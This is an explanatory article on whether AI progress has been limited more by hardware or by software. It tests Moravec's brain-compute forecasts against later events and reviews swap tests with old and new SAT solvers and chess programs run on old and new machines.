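# Whether AI progress is limited more by hardware or by software: testing past predictions

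## What it means for AI to be limited by hardware or by software

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves when engineers build faster and cheaper computers and when researchers find better programs to run on them. For about half a century, people have forecast AI by assuming that either hardware or software limits its progress. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for instance, expected AI to keep pace with computer power. The dates given in many of those forecasts have now passed. Researchers have also run old programs on new machines, and new programs on old machines, to measure how much hardware and software each contributed. The answer matters in practice because forecasters can predict much of AI's future from the price and supply of chips only if computing power, rather than ideas, sets the pace.

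### The inputs

Hardware covers the speed, memory, price and quantity of the computing machinery available to AI. A laboratory that buys twice as many chips of the same design has more hardware, even though no engineer has improved anything. Software is everything else that makes a system perform better with the same amount of computation. It includes algorithms (the step-by-step procedures a program follows), training methods, and data (the examples a system learns from).

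Counting data as software is a convention that not everyone follows. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) lists algorithms, data and computing power as three separate drivers of AI. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's essay for the research organization Epoch AI, counts better data as software progress because it reduces the computation needed to reach a given capability. In practice, improvements in data and algorithms are hard to separate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that newer models needed less data, but could not determine whether the data had improved or the algorithms had become better at using it.

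Compute is the amount of calculation a system uses, usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For language models, Ho and colleagues use the approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute for training, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A machine that sustains 10¹⁴ FLOP per second needs about two weeks for that, and ten such machines need under a day and a half if the work divides cleanly. Training on more text takes more compute, so the quantity of data counts partly as hardware, while its quality counts as software.

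### Contribution and scarcity

The input that contributed more to past AI progress, whether hardware or software, may not be the one that is scarce now and limits the next step.

In 2000, an imaginary laboratory has machines that can train a network of at most 10 million connections. Its training methods fail on networks with more than 8 million, so its largest useful network has 8 million connections. By 2010 both limits have grown tenfold, to 100 million and 80 million, and the largest useful network has 80 million. Hardware and software have improved at the same rate, but neither improvement would have done much alone. With the new machines and the old methods, the laboratory would still be limited to 8 million connections, and with the new methods and the old machines it would reach only 10 million.

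The scarce input in 2010 is much easier to identify. If the laboratory buys ten times as many machines, the largest useful network still has 80 million connections. If it improves its methods by a quarter, the figure rises to 100 million. Software is therefore the binding constraint, meaning the input whose increase would raise capability most at that moment. The term is familiar from development economics, where *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) applied the idea to countries whose economies fail to grow. The binding constraint also changes over time. Once the laboratory's methods can handle more than 100 million connections, the machines become the limit.

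Something like this may have happened with language models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models and found that better data had saved more compute than better model design. They warn against concluding that design mattered little. As models and computer clusters grow, memory runs out, and training becomes unstable and too slow to finish. Much of the work on model design went into pushing back these limits, and they argue that its main value was making larger amounts of compute usable. Experiments on small models would mostly miss this benefit, because small models never run into those limits.

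### Substitutes and complements

How far one input can stand in for another is an old problem in economics, and economists have a number for it, the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to a different pair of inputs, researchers' labor and the compute for their experiments. The same formula serves for hardware H and software S:

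F = (γH^ρ + (1 − γ)S^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the output, here some measure of capability, and γ is the weight on hardware. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one makes up for a lack of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements. At σ = 0 they are perfect complements, and the scarcer one alone sets the output, as in the imaginary laboratory. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the product H^γ × S^(1−γ).

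The table gives the output when hardware stays at 1, software grows from 1, and the two carry equal weight.

| σ | Software × 10 | Software × 100 | Software × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

At σ = 0.5, making software a thousand times better almost doubles output, but no further improvement in software can make it fully double. At σ = 2, output can keep rising without limit as software improves.

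The claim that hardware accounts for, say, 60% of progress has a stable meaning at σ = 1, at least on a logarithmic scale, because a 10% rise in hardware always produces the same percentage rise in output. If hardware and software are complements instead, the effect of more hardware depends on how good the software already is, so hardware's share of progress changes from year to year.

σ is hard to measure. Whitfill and Wu estimated it in two ways from the same 27 yearly records of four AI companies. They got 2.58 when they treated raw research compute as the input, and a figure statistically indistinguishable from zero when they used the number of near-full-size experiments that compute could run.

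### Swap tests

A swap test shows more directly how hardware and software combine, because it changes one while holding the other fixed. It runs old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware. Adding the old-with-old and new-with-new pairings gives four results, and any difference between two results from the same machine must come from the software.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this with SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. They gave three old solvers and three new ones the same 200 problems, with 15 minutes for each, on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. These are the average shares of problems solved:

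| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers (1996–2003) | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| New solvers (2016–2019) | 46.8% | 95.5% |

The new machine alone adds about 14 percentage points and the new solvers alone add about 20. Together they add 69, about twice the sum of the separate gains. Hardware's share therefore depends on which change comes first. If the machine changes first, hardware adds 14 points and software the other 55. If the solvers change first, software adds 20 and hardware the other 49. Both calculations are correct. A common solution is to take the average over the possible orders, an average game theorists call the Shapley value. This gives hardware 31 points and software 38. It is a fair way to divide the credit, but it doesn't show that about 35 of the 69 points required both changes.

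Some of that joint gain may come from the choice of problems. Fichte and colleagues did not use an older collection because modern solvers could easily solve almost all of it, and the table would have looked different on that collection. They also say that hardware and algorithms can't be fully separated, since programmers write for the machines they have and chip designers respond to what programs need. They suggest tuning for modern machines as one reason the newest solver, a competition winner, did poorly on the 1999 computer.

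Inputs do not always depend on each other this much. Patel and Han ran a swap test entirely within software, combining model designs from different years with training text datasets from different years. Adding a design effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, so interaction between the two could explain little of it, at least in the small models they tested.

A swap test also can't show whether people needed better hardware to discover a piece of software, because it measures only what the finished program does. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that some improvements look modest in small experiments and pay off only in large ones. A researcher without big machines might discard such an idea, so some of the progress that the test attributes to software may have needed hardware to discover.

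### Measuring software in units of compute

Five extra points on a mathematics exam may represent a very different amount of progress from five extra points on a reading test. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) therefore convert improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement as the change in software.

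Suppose a model trained with 10²² FLOP scores 60% on some test, and a new technique raises the score to 70% with the same compute. Without the technique, reaching 70% would take 5 × 10²² FLOP. The technique's compute-equivalent gain is the compute needed without it divided by the compute used with it, which is 5. Davidson and colleagues caution that a gain of 5 on one test doesn't make a technique equivalent to five times the training in general. Teaching a model to use a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic, while extra training tends to help with most things.

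Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and many estimates of it include the effect of better data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the software's compute-equivalent gain. Hernandez and Brown gave an early estimate. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute in the largest AI training runs grew about 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell by a factor of 25. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. On this estimate, someone using only 2012 methods would have needed 7.5 million times the compute of 2012's largest runs to match the leading systems of 2018. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about 80% of that growth and software for 20%. Such percentages are common in the literature, and they depend on the assumption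 that the two inputs multiply.

The figure of 25 is the weaker of the two. It comes from one task, and Hernandez and Brown thought it was probably too low, because a measure that starts from an existing result leaves out the advances that made the result possible. An older game-playing program might have needed a thousand times more compute, or even more, to play Go as well as AlphaGo, the program that beat top professionals, but nobody ran that experiment, so trend lines don't include the saving.

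Another difficulty, raised by Gundlach and colleagues, is that the gain may not be a single number. Some software changes are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain grows with the amount of compute used. The move from an older network design called the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, seems to be one of these. A series of increasingly large modern models shows rising software gains when measured against an LSTM, but a constant gain of about 2, and so no progress from one model to the next, when measured against a plain transformer. Separate gains also don't always multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of improvements one at a time, the product of the individual gains was 21.7, but the same improvements combined gave a gain of only 7.9.

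### Evidence from the historical record

Controlled experiments are expensive at the scale of modern AI, so most estimates come from statistics on past systems. Ho and colleagues collected test results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula in which a model's error falls as its size, amount of training text and year of publication increase. The year stands in for software, so if a 2022 model beats a 2016 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, they attribute the difference to better methods.

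Bigger budgets and better methods tended to arrive together, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge makes their effects hard to separate. The formula also assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given date, which Ho calls "clearly false" in an essay for Epoch AI. Simpler methods have problems too. One such method tracks the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair would imply a fivefold saving every month, or 244 million-fold in a year. Ho sets such results aside as outliers.

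Old forecasts are a different kind of evidence, because the forecasters committed to an answer before they could know whether it was right. A forecast is checkable if it has a date, a measurable outcome and a judge whom both sides accept. Without a judge, forecasters tend to grade themselves. The forecast "Computers will soon translate well" would meet all three conditions if it were rewritten as "By the end of 2030 a program will translate these 100 news articles, and a panel of three professional translators will accept at least 90."

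Even a prediction that clearly came true proves little about the reasoning behind it. Suppose a hardware theory gave an event a 60% chance of happening by the predicted date, and a rival software theory gave it 50%. If the event happens, someone who started out undecided between the two should now give the hardware theory about a 55% chance of being right. People also tend to remember the forecasters who were right, who may have just been lucky. If 32 people each make five predictions that are no better than coin flips, on average one of them gets all five right.

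Forecasts are more informative when they spell out an intermediate step, such as "computers will reach this speed by this year, and will therefore be able to do this task." Each half can then be checked separately. If computers reach the speed on schedule but still can't do the task, something besides hardware was lacking. If programs can do the task on much slower machines than the forecaster thought necessary, the forecaster underestimated software. If both halves come true on time, hardware may have been the limit, but usually software could have been too, because programmers were also making progress during those years.

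## Moravec's forecast that AI would keep pace with computer power

Hans Moravec based his forecasts of AI on forecasts of computer power. He estimated how much calculation the human brain does, worked out when an affordable computer would do as much, and expected machines with human abilities at about that time. He first made the argument in 1976, as a graduate student at Stanford University's AI laboratory. The best-known version dates from 1998, when he was at Carnegie Mellon University. In it he predicted that home computers would match the brain's computing power before 2030.

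### The 1976 essay

By the mid-1970s AI had little to show for twenty years of work, and many leading researchers thought that it lacked a theory of intelligence. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, instead blamed a lack of computing power. He compared AI with early aviation. Birds and insects showed that flight was possible, but inventors without a strong engine struggled no matter how carefully they shaped their wings. With enough power even "a shingle will fly", and engineers can improve a bad aeroplane by experiment once it is in the air. Researchers with fast machines could try out crude programs, compare them and build on the ones that worked. Moravec also suspected that intelligence was easier to build than people assumed, since it had evolved separately in octopuses, birds and mammals.

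Moravec first measured the shortfall for eyesight. He estimated that the human visual system carries out 10,000 simple operations per second, each on a whole image of a million points. The laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, would have needed about 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this figure to 100,000 because a program could skip parts of the picture. He then compared the whole brain with the whole machine by the number of bits each could change per second. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second. That gives 40 trillion bits per second, about a million times the PDP-10's maximum.

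Moravec expected falling prices to close this gap soon. The cost of an electronic component, adjusted for gains in speed and reliability, had fallen tenfold every five years. He predicted a hundredfold fall over the next five years, as manufacturers put microcomputers into stoves and cars, and a tenfold fall over the five years after that. He thought $1,000 already bought a machine somewhat weaker than the PDP-10, so a million dollars bought a thousand of them in 1976. By his forecast, it would buy the equivalent of a million such machines by 1986, enough to match a brain.

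Computers did not get cheap nearly that fast. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, Moravec (1998) listed what AI laboratories had paid for their machines. A typical workstation of the mid-1980s cost about $10,000 and ran at about 1 MIPS, slightly faster than a PDP-10. At that price, a million dollars bought the power of about a hundred PDP-10s, so the forecast was too high by a factor of roughly 10,000. Because hardware fell so far short of the forecast, the state of AI in 1986 doesn't show whether enough hardware would produce AI.

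Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power also kept rising. His earlier figure of a million PDP-10s comes to about 1 million MIPS. In 1988 he first published an estimate of ten trillion operations per second, or 10 million MIPS, which he repeated in *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991). By 1998 his estimate was 100 million MIPS.

### From the retina to the whole brain

The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, gave Moravec a rate of exchange between nerves and computers. Biologists understood it unusually well, and roboticists had written programs that did a similar job. About a million nerve fibers carry its output to the brain. Each fiber signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images per second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore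 takes:

100 instructions × 1 million detections × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

The human brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computation per cubic millimeter as the retina, matching all of it would take 100,000 times the retina's 1,000 MIPS, or 100 million MIPS.

Moravec had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, not simulations of each neuron. His figure allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate it.

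The weak point is the step from the retina to the rest of the brain, which Moravec called "a risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. The journal printed several readers' objections with his answers as *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998). Anders Sandberg pointed out that the retina is flat and highly specialized, whereas the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more computing. By counting signals between groups of cortical neurons, Sandberg estimated 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

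Sandberg also noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. By his arithmetic, the requirement would be 1 million to 10 million MIPS, which is below Moravec's figure, although Sandberg concluded that the figure was too low. Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than the number of neurons, because evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one large one. Estimates of the requirement therefore range from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS, depending on the method.

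Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power, 100 million MIPS, in two ways. First, if each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte per MIPS, the same ratio that ordinary computers had kept since the 1940s. Second, he compared the brain with Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 using chips equivalent to about 3 million MIPS. This comparison supports his estimate only if a champion's brain works at one-thirtieth of its normal efficiency when it plays chess. Moravec called that plausible, but he had no separate evidence for it.

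Moravec took the date from a chart of how much computing $1,000 bought in each year since 1900. The doubling time shrank from two years to 18 months in the 1980s and to about 12 months in the late 1990s. He chose $1,000 because he thought a machine with human abilities would make economic sense only if it cost less than a human. If the trend held, home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. He expected the largest supercomputers to pass that level within about a decade, but thought their owners would keep using them for physics. He told one of his commentators that he was working toward "AI around 2020".

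### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, while AI made little progress. This seemed to contradict the idea that AI keeps pace with computers, but Moravec answered that AI researchers hadn't had the faster machines. In the late 1950s the few AI centers owned some of the largest computers of the day, which ran at a sizable fraction of 1 MIPS. Then money became scarce, the number of research groups grew, and laboratories bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. Through 1990 a single AI program had roughly 1 MIPS or less to run on, while the price of such a machine fell from a few million dollars in the 1960s to $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 a few years later and $1,000 in 1990.

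After 1990 the computing power available to one program rose quickly, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec credited this rise with making it possible for programs to read text and recognize speech, and for robot vehicles to drive across the country, whereas those of the 1980s could not reliably cross a room. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP solved an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, and the same search would have taken nearly five years at 1 MIPS.

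In 1976, however, Moravec had explained the slow progress differently. He wrote that computers had been improving tenfold every five years but results were still "embarrassingly sparse" because the remaining gap was so large. Slow progress fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence for either. The revival of the 1990s is better evidence, although researchers were also turning to programs that learned from examples at the time. Moravec's record doesn't separate the effect of that change from the effect of growing computer power.

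The economist Robin Hanson asked whether AI progress was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one anyone in AI had. If the typical computer mattered, Hanson argued, funders could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the fastest, Moravec needed to show how fast that computer was. Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer. A few laboratories did receive Connection Machines, which had thousands of tiny processors, but when he tried to run his robot program on one in 1992, he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 from the computer on his desk.

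He then worked through Hanson's suggestion with a small model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach full AI in year 20, when a workstation reaches 100 million MIPS. If funders keep only ten of the researchers and spend the savings on computers, each of the ten has enough computing power by year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in time, because discovery involves luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". So even he treated computing power and human trial and error as complements, since hardware set the earliest possible date for full AI but researchers still had to find the programs by then.

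Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Progress had followed computer speed in chess, image analysis and speech recognition, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to need fast machines. They worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and Moravec's examples are no evidence about those problems. Moravec answered that these researchers had made a "giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious surface of thought. He believed that most human intelligence is unconscious and takes huge amounts of computing and knowledge. He granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous machines, but he still considered computer power "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of 1998.

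### The view that computers were already fast enough

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name and ran the Stanford laboratory where Moravec wrote his 1976 essay, held the opposite view for decades. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier, which Moravec had judged a million times too weak, were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a computer needs a great deal of calculation to match a person, its programmers have failed to understand how the task works. He added that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, and that nobody could therefore predict when human-level AI would come.

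McCarthy's example was the board game Go, which computers still played very badly in 2007. Human players divide a position into parts, study each part and then consider how the parts interact, and McCarthy thought that programs lacked this mechanism. AlphaGo beat top professionals about a decade later. Its designers needed new ideas, but they did not have to work out the mental steps that McCarthy described. They trained neural networks on a very large number of games and combined the networks with search, using so much computing power that McCarthy would have taken it as a sign of poor understanding.

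*Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976) disputes Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and that computers were merely too slow to use them. Someone, almost certainly McCarthy, saved the unsigned file in McCarthy's computer directory less than three weeks after the date on Moravec's essay. The writer replied that a slow computer should then be able to solve such a problem slowly. By Moravec's own figures, the visual system performs 1,000 operations on each image, and the PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for each operation, so one picture would take 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time without producing a program that could do this. The writer doubted that current ideas would be enough even with a billion times the computing power, but accepted that the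 shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

The 2012 network AlexNet helps to judge this exchange. It needs about 1.4 billion operations to classify a photograph. A 1-MIPS machine could do that in under half an hour if it read the network's parameters from disk, since they would not fit in memory. McCarthy was right that the speed of a PDP-10 did not rule out a program that recognized objects, but nobody knew how to write one by hand. AlexNet learned to recognize objects from 1.2 million labeled photographs. Its training took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would take about 15,000 years at 1 MIPS.

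Marvin Minsky, who cofounded MIT's AI laboratory, agreed with McCarthy about hardware. In *Smart Machines*, Minsky (1996) wrote that computers were already "powerful enough to simulate such artificial minds", provided people could describe those minds clearly enough to program them. In a 2007 interview with Discover, he said he thought he could build a thinking machine in three to five years with five good programmers. He believed AI had stalled because the field "ran out of high-level thinkers". In *HAL Isn't Here?*, the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram also said that standard computers were fast enough and that basic scientific ideas were missing.

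Minsky's estimate of human memory shows how far apart the two camps were. Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, drew on experiments in which people never retained more than about 2 bits per second for long. Someone who learned at that rate for twelve hours a day over 100 years would store about 3 billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Moravec's figure of 100 million megabytes is more than 250,000 times as much, partly because Minsky counted what people can recall and Moravec counted the brain's whole storage. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters that take up about 2.8 trillion bits, roughly 900 times Minsky's figure and about a 300th of Moravec's.

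Moravec found his opponents' view plausible for reasoning but "preposterous for sensing". He pointed out in *ripples and puddles* that eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second, enough to overwhelm any computer of the time. Nobody has since found the compact program that McCarthy and Minsky had in mind. It may still exist, and better software keeps reducing the compute needed for a given result. But the systems that revived AI all came from methods that use far more computing than either man thought necessary.

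### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), concluded in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that 70 years of AI research show that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that researchers plan as if their computers will stay the same. With a fixed amount of computing, the obvious way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge, such as chess strategy or the structure of speech. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years a simpler method that can use the extra power outperforms the hand-built one. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computing power grows.

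Unlike Moravec, Sutton did not rely on an estimate of the brain's computing power. He also did not think hardware alone was enough, since search and learning are software. His lesson is mostly advice about which software to write, and it favors improvements whose benefits grow with computing power.

Sutton has doubts about whether language models exemplify the bitter lesson, though they look like its best example. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) quotes his remark from September 2025 that such models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". That knowledge comes from the training text rather than from rules written by programmers. If data counts as software, the success of language models is evidence that both hardware and software matter.

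### What a home computer can do now

Moravec stated his requirement in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), whereas makers of AI chips quote FLOP per second. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, while an instruction may do arithmetic, fetch a number from memory or choose which step comes next. Graphics chips reach very high FLOP rates by doing the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, and they lose most of that advantage when a program keeps branching in different directions.

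Whether the hardware forecast came true depends on this difference. The RTX 5090, a graphics card that Nvidia launched in January 2025 for home computers, performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Its list price was $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. A sixteen-core desktop processor running at 5 billion cycles per second reaches about 320,000 MIPS, even if every core completes four instructions per cycle.

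| | Moravec's requirement | Home hardware in 2025 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (graphics card) | 10¹⁴ operations per second | about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | none |
| General instructions (desktop processor) | 100 million MIPS | about 320,000 MIPS | about 300-fold |
| Memory (graphics card) | 100 million megabytes | 32,000 megabytes | about 3,000-fold |

The graphics card is the fairer comparison for the retina, since detecting edges at a million points is uniform arithmetic, which such chips do well. By that measure, Moravec's forecast came true about five years before his deadline. His own experience with the Connection Machine suggests that programs that are harder to split into parallel parts would benefit less from such chips, so the processor's figure is the better measure for them. AI has partly avoided this problem because researchers adopted neural networks, which consist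 almost entirely of uniform arithmetic.

Moravec was badly wrong about memory. The ratio of one megabyte per MIPS had held from the first electronic computers to the supercomputers of the 1990s, but it broke down once graphics chips supplied most of the arithmetic.

### What AI can do now

Moravec's predictions about ability are less exact. In the 1998 paper he compared computers to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills. The flood had already covered the lowlands of arithmetic and memorization and had just reached the foothills of chess and theorem proving. He expected it to cover the peaks, which were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, within another half century, or by about 2048. In the commentary he also predicted that robots would move and perceive about as well as a lizard by 2010.

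Moravec's forecast of a lizard-level robot by 2010 was too early, since no robot that year could scramble over rocks and catch insects. His forecast of "AI around 2020" was also too early. GPT-3 wrote fluent prose that year but failed at many simple problems that take several steps of reasoning. As of late 2026, the best systems settle long-open problems in mathematics, write large programs and converse on almost any subject, but robots are still worse than people at handling unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar rooms. Moravec's dates were still much closer than those of the veteran AI researchers who, by his account, scoffed at his forecast in 1998 and thought a few centuries more believable.

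Moravec was right that physical skills would be among the last that AI mastered, but wrong about how AI would develop. He expected a large commercial robot industry to come first and to build up machine intelligence from perception and movement, roughly as evolution had. The systems that now do mathematics learned mainly from text, with no body and little or no experience of the physical world.

### Whether the date supports the brain comparison

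Moravec estimated that the brain runs at 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, a brain performs about 10²³ operations in thirty years (about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds). OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. Its training compute, estimated with the formula C ≈ 6ND, was 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is the same order of magnitude as the thirty-year total and equals about a century of brain activity.

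GPT-3 was nevertheless far less capable than a thirty-year-old. The brain may do more computation than Moravec thought, or it may learn more from each operation than the software of 2020 did. A child also starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and Moravec's figure leaves out the computation involved in that evolution. The comparison doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

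Later training runs have used far more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime, by Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single machine running at Moravec's brain speed would need about 160,000 years to do that much computation, more than 5,000 times as long as a thirty-year-old has lived. The estimate excludes the many experiments that a laboratory runs before it settles on a final design.

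Moravec foresaw that training would take more than one cheap machine. He expected factories to train robot programs on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer inside each robot, and then to copy the trained programs into every robot. Such a supercomputer would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, roughly 1/160 of the number used to train Grok 4. He did not expect anyone to spend as much on computing as AI companies do today. When a reader named David Villa suggested using a supercomputer to create human-level AI, Moravec answered that the project would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars and that too few people saw a need for it. Companies now spend such sums because they can sell the use of one trained model to millions of customers.

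Moravec's estimate is a better guide to the computing power needed to run a finished model than to the amount needed to train one. GPT-3 needs about two operations per parameter, or 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations, for each token it produces. A graphics card performing 10¹⁴ operations per second at full efficiency could therefore generate nearly 300 tokens per second, much faster than human speech. However, the model's parameters would fill the memory of eleven such cards. Later forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra in 2020, estimated the compute for training and running separately.

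A nearly correct date is also weak evidence for Moravec's estimate that matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, because when computer power grows exponentially, a large error in the estimate shifts the date only slightly. Moravec reckoned that a personal computer of 1999 was a million times too weak. The graphics card of 2025 closed that gap in 26 years, or one doubling every 1.3 years. At that pace, an estimate that is a hundred times too high or too low shifts the date by less than nine years. The full range of estimates in the 1998 exchange, from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS, corresponds to a range of only about 17 years.

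The choice of a $1,000 machine affected the date at least as much. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 2005, so by Moravec's measure brain-scale hardware existed two decades before it reached home computers, but no human-level AI followed. Moravec could fairly reply that AI researchers lacked access to such machines and that discovery takes many attempts. In that case, his forecast depended on when computing would become cheap enough for many experiments, which he could have predicted from the price trend without using the retina to estimate the brain's computing power.

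## Old and new chess programs and logic solvers on old and new machines

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½. Deep Blue had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips built only for chess, and it examined about 200 million positions per second. Moravec took its strength as a sign that machine ability follows computer power. IBM's engineers had planned on much the same assumption. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, quote the engineers' estimate that a tenfold increase in speed would add 200 points to the machine's Elo rating.

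Elo ratings are the standard measure of chess strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score of a match. A player rated 200 points higher should score about 76%, and a player rated 400 points higher about 91%. Kasparov's rating was about 2850.

A faster machine helps a chess program by letting it look further ahead. The program tries its own moves, the opponent's replies and its answers to those replies, and then scores the positions it reaches. If each side always had ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead would produce 10,000 positions and looking six ahead would produce a million, so two more moves would take a hundred times as much computation. Better software can get similar results with less computation by skipping hopeless lines or judging positions more accurately. Since both faster hardware and better software can make a program stronger, a swap test can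 measure how much of one has the same effect as a given improvement in the other.

### Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) investigated how slow a computer could be and still play chess like Kasparov if it ran modern software. He used Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016, and simulated 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and against older programs whose ratings he could use for calibration. He imitated slower machines by reducing the number of positions Stockfish could examine, then used old speed tests to work out which real computers could examine that many.

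Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400 at about 100,000 MIPS. At 68 MIPS, its rating fell to 2850, equal to Kasparov's. The 486-DX4, a desktop chip from 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. With 2016 software, an ordinary desktop computer could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did.

Moravec had rated Deep Blue's chips as equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about 44,000 times as much. That ratio is extreme because Deep Blue got most of its strength from its special chips and used fairly simple algorithms. Measured against the best desktop programs of each period, the saving was 100-fold to 1,000-fold by Hippke's estimate, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

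Hippke did not run Stockfish on a real 486, and he left the program's memory at a modern size, which he admitted might be unrealistic for very old machines. He thought his compute estimates were probably within 20% and certainly within 50%, and that the dates could be off by up to two years. These errors are small compared with a hundredfold saving in compute.

A desktop computer in the mid-1990s was fast enough for champion-level chess, but no one had yet written a good enough program. IBM made up for Deep Blue's weaker software with a great deal of hardware. This weakens Moravec's use of Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power, because the compute needed to play like Kasparov depends heavily on the program.

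The saving shrank on the slowest machines. On a 386, the generation before the 486, Stockfish 8 had less of an advantage over the programs of the time, since a very slow computer can't do much with any program. Slow hardware was a bigger handicap for Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network to judge positions. It reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200-MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 needed only about half as much compute for the same rating. Some older machines could not run the larger networks.

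### An old program on a new computer

The reverse experiment gives an old program a modern machine. In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) described an informal version he ran after hearing two strong players attribute ten years of progress in computer chess entirely to faster hardware. He put Komodo 8, a new program, on a smartphone and Deep Shredder 10, a top program from 2006, on a fast desktop computer. The desktop was about 50 times faster, judging by how long Komodo took on each device to look 20 moves ahead. Komodo won four games and drew two.

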